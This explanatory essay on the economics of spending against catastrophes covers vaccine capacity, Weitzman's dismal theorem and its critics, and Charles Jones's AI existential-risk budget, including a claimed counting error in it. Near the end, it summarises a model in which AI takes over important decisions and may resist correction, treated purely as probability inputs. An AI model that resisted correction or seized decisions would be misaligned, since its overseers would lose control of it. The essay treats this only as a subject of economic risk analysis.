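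When Glennerster, Snyder and Tan remove the cut-off on the tail, the programme's net gain rises from $504 billion to $1,255 billion. The larger figure is less certain because the model assumes that vaccines prevent the same share of harm however severe the pandemic is. If a tenth of the population were dying each year, factories might lose staff, suppliers and electricity, so vaccines could help least in the most severe pandemics, where the model estimates the largest benefit.

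The historical record also leaves out engineered diseases. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament that asked for the chance that, by 2100, a genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 10 percent of people within a five-year period. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, said 0.85 percent, and experts in the field said 4 percent. For human extinction, the figures were 0.01 percent and 1 percent. Including engineered pandemics would increase the expected loss. It would also make the estimate less certain, because the two groups differ by a factor of about five on the first question and a hundred on the second.

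### Did better-prepared countries do better?

COVID-19 was a test of general preparedness. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scores countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared this index and a similar one with deaths per million in the first months of the pandemic. The correlations were only 0.31 and 0.37, and several highly ranked countries had severe outbreaks.

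Part of the explanation is timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

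Another part is measurement, because well-prepared countries test more people and record more of their deaths, which makes them look worse. They also tend to have older populations, whom the virus was more likely to kill. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted for both and found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no link between the index and official case counts, but once the analysis allowed for missed cases, a 10 percent higher score went with 13.5 percent fewer infections after 100 days. For deaths after 300 days, the reduction was 10.3 percent, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

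These adjustments have not settled the question. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also standardised their figures for 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but most of the link disappeared when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. They suggest that the index mostly reflects a country's wealth and institutions.

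As with the well-run Israeli companies, countries with high scores differ from the rest in many other ways, so the scores cannot show what another billion dollars of preparation would achieve. They also do not measure how many doses a production line can make. The COVID-19 campaign provides more direct evidence about vaccine capacity, because short supply held it back. Nine months after the first approvals, fewer than half of the world's people, and only 8 percent of people in Africa, had been vaccinated. Some people also refuse vaccines, and a virus may resist them. To allow for these obstacles and for better treatments, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan halve their estimate of the harm that vaccines could prevent.

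### Idle factories and shrinking budgets

Vaccine capacity built for a pandemic may go unused for decades. At 8 percent depreciation and no upkeep, less than half of it would remain after ten years and almost none after 65, the average wait for a significant pandemic. Upkeep over 65 years would come to about $325 billion before discounting, more than five times the cost of building. The gain depends on governments continuing these payments, which they find easy to stop in a decade without a pandemic.

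Standby factories can also fail when they are needed. Emergent BioSolutions, an American company with a contract to keep capacity in reserve, contaminated batches of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan would guard against this by having reserve factories make other vaccines in normal years, which keeps the staff in practice and brings in rent. On their figures, the stakes are so high that the programme would still pay for itself if the factories had only a one in ten chance of working when needed.

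The model's price for keeping capacity available may be a weaker point. The European Union pays about €160 million a year to reserve production of 325 million doses, or roughly 53 US cents per dose. At that price, reserving 24 billion two-dose courses would cost about $25 billion a year, five times the upkeep in the model. The expected present value of these payments until the next significant pandemic would be about $460 billion, which would use up most of the $539 billion gain. The comparison is rough, because the European contracts buy a guaranteed quantity of vaccine, while the 24 billion courses include capacity that would turn out to be useless. But if the real price were that high, the best programme would be considerably smaller, even though the expected loss from pandemics would be the same.

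The United States has reserved capacity for about 150 million doses a year, and the European Union for 325 million. Together that is about 240 million courses, 1 percent of what Glennerster, Snyder and Tan recommend. By the time they published, some owners of mRNA plants had begun to close them or convert them to other uses as demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell.

American support for the technology then shrank. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled awards totalling $766 million to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August it said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, offered Moderna about $54 million to continue developing the bird flu vaccine. In January 2026 the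 United States also left the World Health Organization, of which it had been the largest donor.

Most of the cancelled money was for research rather than factories. But mRNA accounts for a third of the programme's capacity and, if both technologies work, nearly half of the vaccine it would make in the first six months after approval. An American programme with the same capacity per person would cost about $2.5 billion to build and $200 million a year to maintain. The Moderna awards were worth almost a third of that building cost.

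## Climate catastrophe: when the expected loss may have no finite value

The calculations for dikes, data breaches and vaccines counted every dollar of loss equally. That is reasonable when a loss takes a small share of what people have, but a dollar matters more to someone who has lost nearly everything. Economists account for this with a utility function, which assigns a level of well-being to each level of wealth. With logarithmic utility, each halving of wealth lowers well-being by the same amount, so falling from $2,000 to $1,000 is as bad as falling from $200,000 to $100,000.

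A person with logarithmic utility who has a 10 percent chance of losing 90 percent of their wealth faces an expected loss of 9 percent. The average logarithm (in base ten) of the share they will keep is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, which is the logarithm of 0.794. The gamble is therefore as bad as a certain loss of 20.6 percent of their wealth, and they would pay up to that much to remove the risk. A spending ceiling set at the expected loss would be less than half as high as it should be.

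Economists usually measure risk aversion with a number, η. A person who consumes an amount C values one more unit of consumption in proportion to C^(−η), and η = 1 gives logarithmic utility. Studies of financial markets and whole economies usually put η between 2 and 5 (Martin and Pindyck 2015, *Averting Catastrophes*). The table shows the largest share of wealth that people would pay to remove a 10 percent chance of each of four losses.

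| Loss if it happens | Expected loss | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% | 9% | 21% | 47% | 70% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 37% | 91% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 9.99% | 50% | 99% | 99.7% |

Between the second row and the last, the expected loss hardly changes, but the willingness to pay rises towards everything the person has.

### Protection that only lowers the odds

These figures are for removing a risk completely. Most protection only makes a loss less likely, and then risk aversion can reduce spending. Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 20 percent chance of losing $90,000 and can halve that chance for $8,000. The expected loss falls by $9,000, so someone who cares only about averages should pay. A person with logarithmic utility should narrowly refuse, and a more cautious person should refuse firmly, because the loss would still happen one time in ten and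 the fee would then take $8,000 of the last $10,000. Yet the person with logarithmic utility would pay nearly $37,000 to remove the risk completely.

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which is spending that shrinks a loss, from self-protection, which is spending that lowers its probability. They noted that self-protection can appeal even to people who enjoy risk. In 1985 Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt proved that a more risk-averse person always buys more self-insurance but may buy more or less self-protection. A planner therefore cannot simply add a margin for risk aversion to a budget based on averages. The margin depends on how much risk remains and how badly the expense would hurt if the disaster happened anyway.

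### The dismal theorem

Climate change could in principle impoverish everyone at once. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody can put a firm limit on the damage. He started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a lasting doubling of carbon dioxide. Roughly averaged, they gave a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. To allow for carbon released by thawing soils, he raised these thresholds to 10°C and 20°C, and called the resulting numbers "wildly uncertain". In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a narrower range, judging climate sensitivity very likely to be between 2 and 5°C. Weitzman's theorem does not depend on these figures.

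The theorem starts from a forecast of Y, the logarithm of consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, with today's consumption set at one. Suppose Y follows a bell curve, and the forecaster knows its centre but has to estimate its spread from n observations, which Weitzman likens to n scientific studies. Many spreads fit the data, so the forecaster averages their bell curves, giving more weight to those that fit better. A few of these curves are very wide, and they dominate the average far from the centre. The result is a Student t distribution, whose height far from the centre falls as a power of the distance, with exponent n + k, where k stands for the strength of prior knowledge.

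Estimating the spread from data, instead of knowing it exactly, changes probabilities little near the centre but enormously in the tail. With ten observations and a standard neutral prior, an outcome five standard deviations below the centre has a probability of about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million if the forecaster knew the spread exactly. At ten standard deviations, the two probabilities are about 1 in a million and less than 1 in 10^23. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

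An extra unit of future consumption adds utility of C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls, while the probability shrinks only as a power of |Y|. Suppose that n + k is 11 and η is 2. Moving from Y = −20 to Y = −40 divides the probability by about 2,000 and multiplies the utility of an extra unit by more than 10^17. The sum of probability times utility over all outcomes is therefore infinite. This sum measures how much people today would give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future, so their willingness to pay has no limit. Weitzman showed that the result also holds for distributions other than the bell curve, because uncertainty about the spread fattens their tails in the same way.

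The infinity comes from outcomes that are hard to take literally. In this example, the products start to rise only when Y is below about −5.5, which is less than half a percent of today's consumption and too little for anyone to live on. Weitzman therefore put a floor under consumption and tied it to a number λ, which is like the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. With η = 2 the floor is 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 100 times yearly consumption, roughly the usual figure for one person's life, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. The figure for civilisation should be much larger, but nobody knows how much. The dismal theorem proper is that, for any amount of data and prior knowledge, the sum grows without limit as λ rises.

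In one of Weitzman's examples, the amount society would pay to remove a risk depends heavily on λ. The risk is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life, so the expected loss is about half a percent of consumption. With η = 2, society would pay 33 percent of its consumption if λ is 100, 83 percent if λ is 1,000, and 98 percent if λ is 10,000.

### What follows for a climate budget

Weitzman said he was not concluding that the world should spend nearly everything on climate change. The theorem covers the value of removing a risk, but the best budget also depends on what a policy costs and how much of the risk it would remove.

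His own conclusions were more modest. He argued that economists who leave extreme outcomes out of a cost-benefit study of climate policy should have to explain why those outcomes do not matter, and that computer simulations of the policy should include outcomes that destroy 99 percent of consumption or more, however unlikely. He thought the theorem favoured more caution about emissions but did not know how much more. He also called for research into how fat the tail is, and into emergency measures such as putting reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere. For him the key economic questions were what it would cost to thin the tail and how much thinner that spending would make it, which are questions about marginal return.

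### How special are the conditions?

William Nordhaus of Yale, whose DICE model is one of the standard tools for weighing climate policy, first replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. Under weak tail dominance, rare events strongly affect the answer, but the answer approaches a fixed value as the analyst includes rarer ones. Under strong tail dominance, which the dismal theorem describes, it never does. Suppose a town sets building rules by planning for the 100-year earthquake, then the 1,000-year and the 10,000-year earthquake. If the safe distance from the fault keeps growing without limit as the town plans for rarer earthquakes, the town has no best rule.

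Nordhaus argued that Weitzman's dismal theorem, under which the expected loss from climate change can be infinite, needs special assumptions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption nears zero. Under that assumption, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would destroy all consumption, even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). In practice, societies accept tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive.

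The infinite result also assumes a sufficiently fat tail. If the chance of consumption falling below a small fraction c of its present level is proportional to c^κ, the expected value of an extra unit is infinite only when η is at least κ. To estimate κ, Nordhaus used falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the periods and by more than half in 1.1 percent. Most of his estimates of κ were between 2.3 and 4.5. Taking 3 as representative, he concluded that an infinite result would require η to be at least 4, which he thought too high.

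The evidence is less reassuring than that. Nordhaus seems to have added one to the threshold when his estimates already included the extra one, so with κ = 3 the result is infinite once η reaches 3, which is inside the usual range of 2 to 5. For falls of more than 70 percent, his estimate of κ is only about 2.4, though it rests on very few cases, the most extreme all from Liberia. National collapses are also an imperfect guide to a global one, because a ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid, while after a global collapse there would be nobody to help.

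Nordhaus also argued that warming has physical limits. He estimated from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by at most about 11°C, and suggested ruling out anything above 12°C. A firm limit makes the expected loss finite if the damage from 12°C of warming is finite.

For anyone setting a budget, his most important objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. The expected loss can be infinite while the benefit of every available measure is finite. If no technology could stop the largest asteroids, the chance of one destroying everything would add to the expected loss but would not change the best defence budget, because a measure should be judged only on the outcomes it changes.

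### Limits on utility

Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to the treatment of utility. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), he compared two forecasts of warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C, but the chance of more than 20°C is about 1 in 22,000 in the thin-tailed forecast and 1.7 percent in the fat-tailed one. For simplicity, he assumed that warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. This assumption is deliberately severe, since 10°C destroys 91 percent of consumption, compared with 19 percent in Nordhaus's DICE model.

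Without a limit on utility, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption (which is 1 if there is no warming) is 13 under the thin-tailed forecast and infinite under the fat-tailed one. Pindyck assumed that this value stops rising once consumption is low enough, since zero consumption means death and people put a finite value on avoiding death. The table applies this assumption to his two forecasts with η = 2.

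| The value of an extra unit stops rising when consumption falls to | Thin-tailed forecast | Fat-tailed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of normal | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% of normal | 13 | 63 |
| 0.1% of normal | 13 | 298 |
| no limit | 13 | infinite |

In the first row, the thin-tailed forecast gives a slightly larger value because it puts more probability on the moderately bad outcomes of two to four degrees. So a fat tail does not by itself justify more spending. But the fat-tailed column also supports Weitzman's warning that removing the infinity would leave a number that depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The fat-tailed value grows 25-fold between the first row and the third, and no evidence shows which row is right. A physical limit on warming would help more in this example. If warming could not exceed 12°C, as Nordhaus proposed, the fat-tailed value would be about 15, close to the thin-tailed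 one.

### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman replied to Nordhaus's first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He cared more about the underlying ideas than the particular mathematics, and defended them with evidence of how little anyone knows about extreme warming. For 800,000 years, atmospheric carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million and had never risen by more than 25 parts in a thousand years. By 2009 it had reached 385, after rising 25 parts in a decade. Economists using standard models nevertheless recommended letting all greenhouse gases together reach the equivalent of nearly 700 parts, without mentioning that this had no precedent.

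Nordhaus had objected to averaging the extreme percentiles of temperature estimates from separate studies. Weitzman conceded that there was no clearly best way to combine them, but he thought that even a 2 percent chance of warming above 10°C would be alarming.

Weitzman's best argument is about damage, because a limit on warming does not limit the harm that warming does. Economists estimate the damage from 2 or 3°C of warming and then extend a convenient curve to much higher temperatures. Suppose that 2.5°C costs 2.5 percent of consumption. The usual curve divides consumption by 1 + aT², so 10°C of warming costs 29 percent and 20°C costs 62 percent. Weitzman found it more plausible to multiply consumption by e^(−bT²), which raises the losses to 33 percent and 80 percent. The two curves are almost identical at the temperatures for which there are data, but with η = 2, an extra unit of consumption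 at 20°C would be worth about 7 times as much as it is today on the first curve and 26 times as much on the second.

Weitzman also pointed out that Nordhaus's own models use the type of utility function that Nordhaus criticised for producing absurd results. If that function is untrustworthy at low consumption, Weitzman argued, then so are conclusions from models built on it. The two were closer on policy than this argument suggests. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) concludes that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies, and finds no convincing case of strong tail dominance but considers weak tail dominance likely. *Why Extremely Unlikely Climate Events Matter* (Quiggin, 2018) estimates that outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less account for around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate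 change.

### Why an infinite product cannot set or rank budgets

If the expected loss from climate change were infinite, there would be no ceiling on spending, because any outlay is smaller than infinity. The break-even risk reduction would be zero, so a policy that lowered the probability by one part in a trillion would justify any price. The benefit of a policy that halved the probability of the worst outcomes would be undefined, because the expected loss would be infinite both before and after, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value.

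The method also could not rank dangers with infinite possible losses, because a 1 percent chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a one-in-a-billion chance. Weitzman listed several other dangers that might be comparable to climate catastrophe in their worst case, including engineered organisms, asteroids, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation. If their possible losses were also infinite, the method would justify spending all of the world's income on each of them.

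When Weitzman did rank these dangers, he used ordinary evidence. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and he estimated that a climate cataclysm was about 10,000 times more likely over two centuries. He was less worried about genetically modified crops because countless mutations have already undergone natural selection, and few artificial ones are likely to outcompete wild plants. These judgements about probability could not affect the ranking if every product of probability and loss were infinite.

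A planner can still make progress by leaving out the outcomes that a measure would not change. The vaccine programme, for example, was worth its cost even when only moderately severe pandemics were counted. Similarly, a climate policy can be worth its cost if its benefits at 2 to 5°C of warming already exceed that cost. If it is worthwhile only because of what might happen at 15°C, its value depends on a damage curve that nobody can check.

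### Several catastrophes at once

Even when every expected loss is finite, calculating separately for each danger can give the wrong total. In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, a society faces two catastrophes, each certain to halve future consumption unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and in the future. With η = 2 and consumption C, well-being is minus the sum of 1/C over the two periods, so a number closer to zero is better.

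| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would pay up to 40 percent of its consumption to prevent either of two catastrophes alone, and preventing each costs 35 percent. Separate cost-benefit studies would therefore recommend preventing both, but it is best to prevent only one. Paying to prevent the first leaves society poorer, so it values its remaining consumption more highly, and the second catastrophe does less harm to well-being once the first has been prevented. Society would then pay only 33 percent to prevent the second. It would also have paid only 33 percent to prevent the first if the second had never existed, so each danger makes the other more urgent until society prevents one.

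The general rule covers catastrophes that can strike repeatedly at random. For each catastrophe i, let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up permanently to prevent it, and let τ be the share that prevention would actually cost. For η above 1, convert both into units of utility:

Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1.

Society should choose the group of catastrophes for which

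(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) ÷ (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ))

is largest. Martin and Pindyck summarise this as benefits adding and costs multiplying. If society already plans to prevent one catastrophe, a second is worth preventing only if its ratio B/K exceeds 1 + B₁, where B₁ is the benefit of preventing the first. In a study of the second catastrophe alone, a ratio of 1 would be enough.

Taking the most worthwhile project first and then adding others can also fail. Suppose one catastrophe has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. The formula gives 1.33 for preventing only the first, 1.37 for all three, and 1.41 for the two smaller ones. Society should therefore prevent only the two smaller ones, even though it would choose the first if it could prevent only one. To find the best group, a planner generally has to compare every combination.

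Small dangers can have the same effect if there are enough of them. Suppose society would pay 2 percent of consumption to prevent each of many small catastrophes, and preventing each one costs 1.5 percent. It should then prevent only 17 of them if η = 2, and six if η = 4. With logarithmic utility, each decision is independent and the ordinary test works. Partial prevention does not remove the problem, because money spent on one danger still makes society less able to pay for others.

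Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, using figures they call rough. For a climate catastrophe, they assume a yearly chance of 0.4 percent, an average fall in consumption of 20 percent, and a prevention cost of 4 percent of consumption. With η = 2, society would pay 4.8 percent of consumption to prevent it, so prevention passes the ordinary test. But society should also prevent all the other dangers except earthquakes, which raises the required ratio of benefit to cost to about 1.45. Preventing the climate catastrophe reaches only about 1.2, so it fails the stricter test. With η = 4, the willingness to pay for climate rises to 18 percent, because greater risk aversion gives more weight to rare but severe losses. Society should then prevent the climate catastrophe and leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. These calculations require tails thin enough to keep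 well-being finite, an assumption Weitzman doubted.

The interaction between catastrophes is stronger when they kill people. In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Pindyck and Martin (2017) value a life at seven times lifetime consumption. With η = 2, an event that kills 5 percent of the population, about the share that the 1918 flu killed in Europe and the United States, is then as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption. Spending heavily to prevent a major pandemic could therefore crowd out spending to prevent an extreme climate outcome.

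That conflict disappears when prevention is cheap. The vaccine factories described earlier would cost less than a thousandth of one year's world output and avoid losses many times that amount. They would pass even the stricter tests in these examples and leave nearly all of society's income for climate and other dangers.

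## How much a country should spend on AI risk: Charles Jones's calculation

Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated how much a country should spend to lower the chance that advanced AI wipes out humanity. The danger could come from people who use AI to make something like an exceptionally lethal virus, or from a superintelligent AI that humans cannot control. Economists and philosophers call these existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. His paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) concludes that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) every year for a decade to reduce the risk. His main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction and gives no weight to future generations.

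Jones multiplies probability by value at risk, then adjusts the result for how much risk the money removes. The first step gives a sound upper limit on spending. The second step contains an error in counting years, and correcting it reduces the best budget in the main case to zero. The model still supports very large budgets if the risk is several times higher than Jones assumes or if spending reduces it more effectively.

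### A ceiling of $100,000 a person

American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000, more than GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones points out that GDP is a yearly figure, while the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people could pay the $100,000 in yearly instalments of 5 to 10 percent of income.

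He compares this with COVID-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. By staying at home and closing businesses, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, or about $3,400 each. If a life is valued at $10 million, that was worthwhile if it lowered the average person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of the death rate that occurred anyway. The required reduction should be larger, since most victims were old and had fewer years to lose. Jones argues only that a country has already paid that much to reduce a risk smaller than 1 percent, not that 4 percent was the right amount.

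Since the $100,000 is only a ceiling, Jones builds a model to allow for spending that removes just part of the risk.

### From the ceiling to a budget

In the model, a typical person decides what share of income, s, to spend on reducing the risk during a dangerous period of ten years. At the end of it, extinction either happens or does not. More spending means less to consume now and a better chance of living out the remaining years. The best share satisfies

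s/(1 − s) = ε × δ × v,

where ε is the elasticity of risk to spending, δ is the risk that remains after the money is spent, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. This is the earlier rule that the best budget equals the elasticity times the residual expected loss, rewritten as a share of income. With consumption of $56,000 a year, a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes an elasticity of 0.01 as a cautious guess, so that 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by a hundredth of 1 percent. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

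The full model replaces the guessed elasticity with a curve relating spending to risk. Half of the 1 percent risk remains no matter how much is spent. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the rest, which lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent. Jones sets the value of life at $7.5 million instead of $10 million, because a 40-year-old will be 50 when the danger arrives, and he discounts it by 1 percent a year. He sets risk aversion, η, at 2.

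With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. The three factors are then an elasticity of 0.275, a remaining risk of 0.67 percent and a life worth about 103 years of consumption. The value of a life is below 180 years of consumption because of the shorter remaining life, the discounting and the higher value of each dollar to someone who has given up a sixth of their income. When Jones varies the inputs one at a time, the best budget ranges from 5.9 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

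### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million per life, so the cost is about four times the benefit. Even removing the whole one-point risk would be worth only $100,000 a person, and removing the half that Jones considers removable would be worth $50,000.

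The discrepancy arises because the model correctly counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but counts only one year's reduction in consumption as the cost. Because the value of life is also measured in years of consumption, the cost should include all ten years, which makes it ten times larger. The model also treats GDP and consumption as equal, although GDP is larger, but this does not explain the gap. With $56,000 for both, the budget costs $88,000 a person over the ten years and buys a benefit of $23,000 by the model's own discounted value of life.

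In slides from August 2025, Jones describes the baseline as a case in which spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That cut is worth $25,000 a person, while a year's GDP is $85,000 a person. Since returns on this curve diminish, no smaller or larger budget can do well either.

The table shows each of Jones's cases with all the years counted. The third column gives the value, in the model's terms, of the reduction in expected loss from the first dollar spent. If that value is below a dollar, the best budget is zero.

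| Case | Jones's best budget (share of GDP a year) | Loss removed by the first dollar | Best budget with every year counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 | zero |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 | zero |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 | zero |
| 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% | $0.17 | zero |
| 80% of the risk removable | 20.8% | $0.68 | zero |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $0.14 | zero |
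| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | $0.98 | zero |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | $0.21 | zero |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | $0.63 | zero |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | $0.52 | zero |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | $0.26 | zero |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | $1.55 | 4.9% |

The same correction applies to the 1.8 percent from the simple formula. That figure is the total for ten years, about $1,000 a person, so it comes to 0.18 percent a year.

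Jones's opening argument, which divides the $100,000 over 10 or 20 years, does not contain the error, but later versions of the model still do. The August slides use the same equation and report the same results. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still concludes that at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Jones repeated the larger figures in an interview with Gilson (2026), where he put 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

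With the rest of the baseline unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile when the ten-year risk of extinction exceeds about 2.4 percent, and the best budget rises quickly above that level. Because the correction is a factor of ten, the budget Jones published for a 0.5 percent risk, 8.3 percent of GDP a year, is the right one for a 5 percent risk. The 15.8 percent he published for a 1 percent risk is right for a 10 percent risk.

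Some people believe the risk is that high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, but the questions covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and were not about the next ten years. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari also warns that people tend to overstate small probabilities, and quotes critics who think the survey's questions were framed around catastrophe. Jones presented 1 percent as a conservative figure that made his case without such estimates. When every year is counted, his case does rely on them, unless protection is cheaper than he assumes.

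### Why averaging the best budgets gives the wrong budget

Jones's inputs are guesses, so he also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates from 0 to 99 percent. The value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million and the dangerous period from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the draws. It was zero in 33 percent of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent.

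In each draw, the planner knows the true risk and how well the money works, and chooses a budget accordingly. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing which draw it is in, so the average of the planner's budgets is not a recommendation for it. The government should average the return on an extra dollar over all the draws and spend until that average falls to one dollar.

Averaging the best budgets can give a lower or higher figure than finding the best single budget. Suppose the first dollar is equally likely to remove $2 or $20 of expected loss, and spending a fixed sum always halves the remaining risk. The best budget buys 1 halving in the first case and 4.3 in the second, an average of 2.7. But the first dollar removes $11 on average, so the best single budget buys 3.5 halvings. Now suppose the first dollar is equally likely to remove nothing or $1.90. The best budgets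 average about half a halving, but the first dollar removes only 95 cents on average, so the government should spend nothing. The same thing happened with the cybersecurity product that had a one in four chance of working.

Both effects appear in Jones's simulations. If ten years of spending cost only as much as one, as in his model, the best single budget for his range of inputs is between 10 and 11 percent of GDP. That is more than 8.1 percent, the average of the best budgets for each draw. When the cost of all ten years is counted, the best budget is zero in more than four in five draws. Some spending is justified in the other draws, so the average of the best budgets is above zero. But the best single budget is zero, because the first dollar reduces expected loss by only about 50 cents on average.

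Jones also ran a version in which the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent and got an average budget of 20.7 percent of GDP. Counting every year and choosing a single budget reduces this to roughly 4 percent, still more than a trillion dollars a year for the United States.

Lashkari adds that nobody can say how likely each of these inputs is. He suggests that a planner might be averse to ambiguity and choose the budget that does best under the worst plausible probability of catastrophe. That favours a large budget, since the worst plausible probability is high. But a planner who applied the same caution to the effectiveness of spending would assume the money achieves nothing, and would spend nothing. The budget therefore depends on which unknown the planner chooses to be pessimistic about.

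### Higher ceilings without a spending curve

Giving survival a higher value also leads to a large budget. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the rapid growth AI might bring, and how much the planner would pay to remove that risk. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety.

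They divide the risk into steps. AI has to become able to do all economically valuable work (with probability p₁) and take over the important decisions (p₂). Its goals may then conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). Otherwise, they may come to conflict with it later, because the AI resists correction (p₄). The probability of catastrophe is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a probability of 50 percent, the overall probability is 19 percent. If the first step has a probability of 20 percent and each of the others 10 percent, it is 0.38 percent. Growiec and Prettner offer these figures only as illustrations and do not commit to an estimate.

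The risk that the planner would accept depends mainly on risk aversion (η). If AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent, a planner with logarithmic utility (η = 1) would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. The acceptable risk falls to 0.28 percent when η is 1.5 and to about 0.001 percent when η is 2. (The article's text gives the figure for η = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.) When η is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so people who are already rich gain little from becoming vastly richer and lose everything by dying.

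These limits also depend on how close people today are to that upper limit. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, the level below which a person dies. Their tables imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times subsistence, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. If the true multiple were 100, the acceptable risk with η at 1.5 would rise about twentyfold, from 0.28 percent to about 6 percent. No survey or market price supports one multiple over the other.

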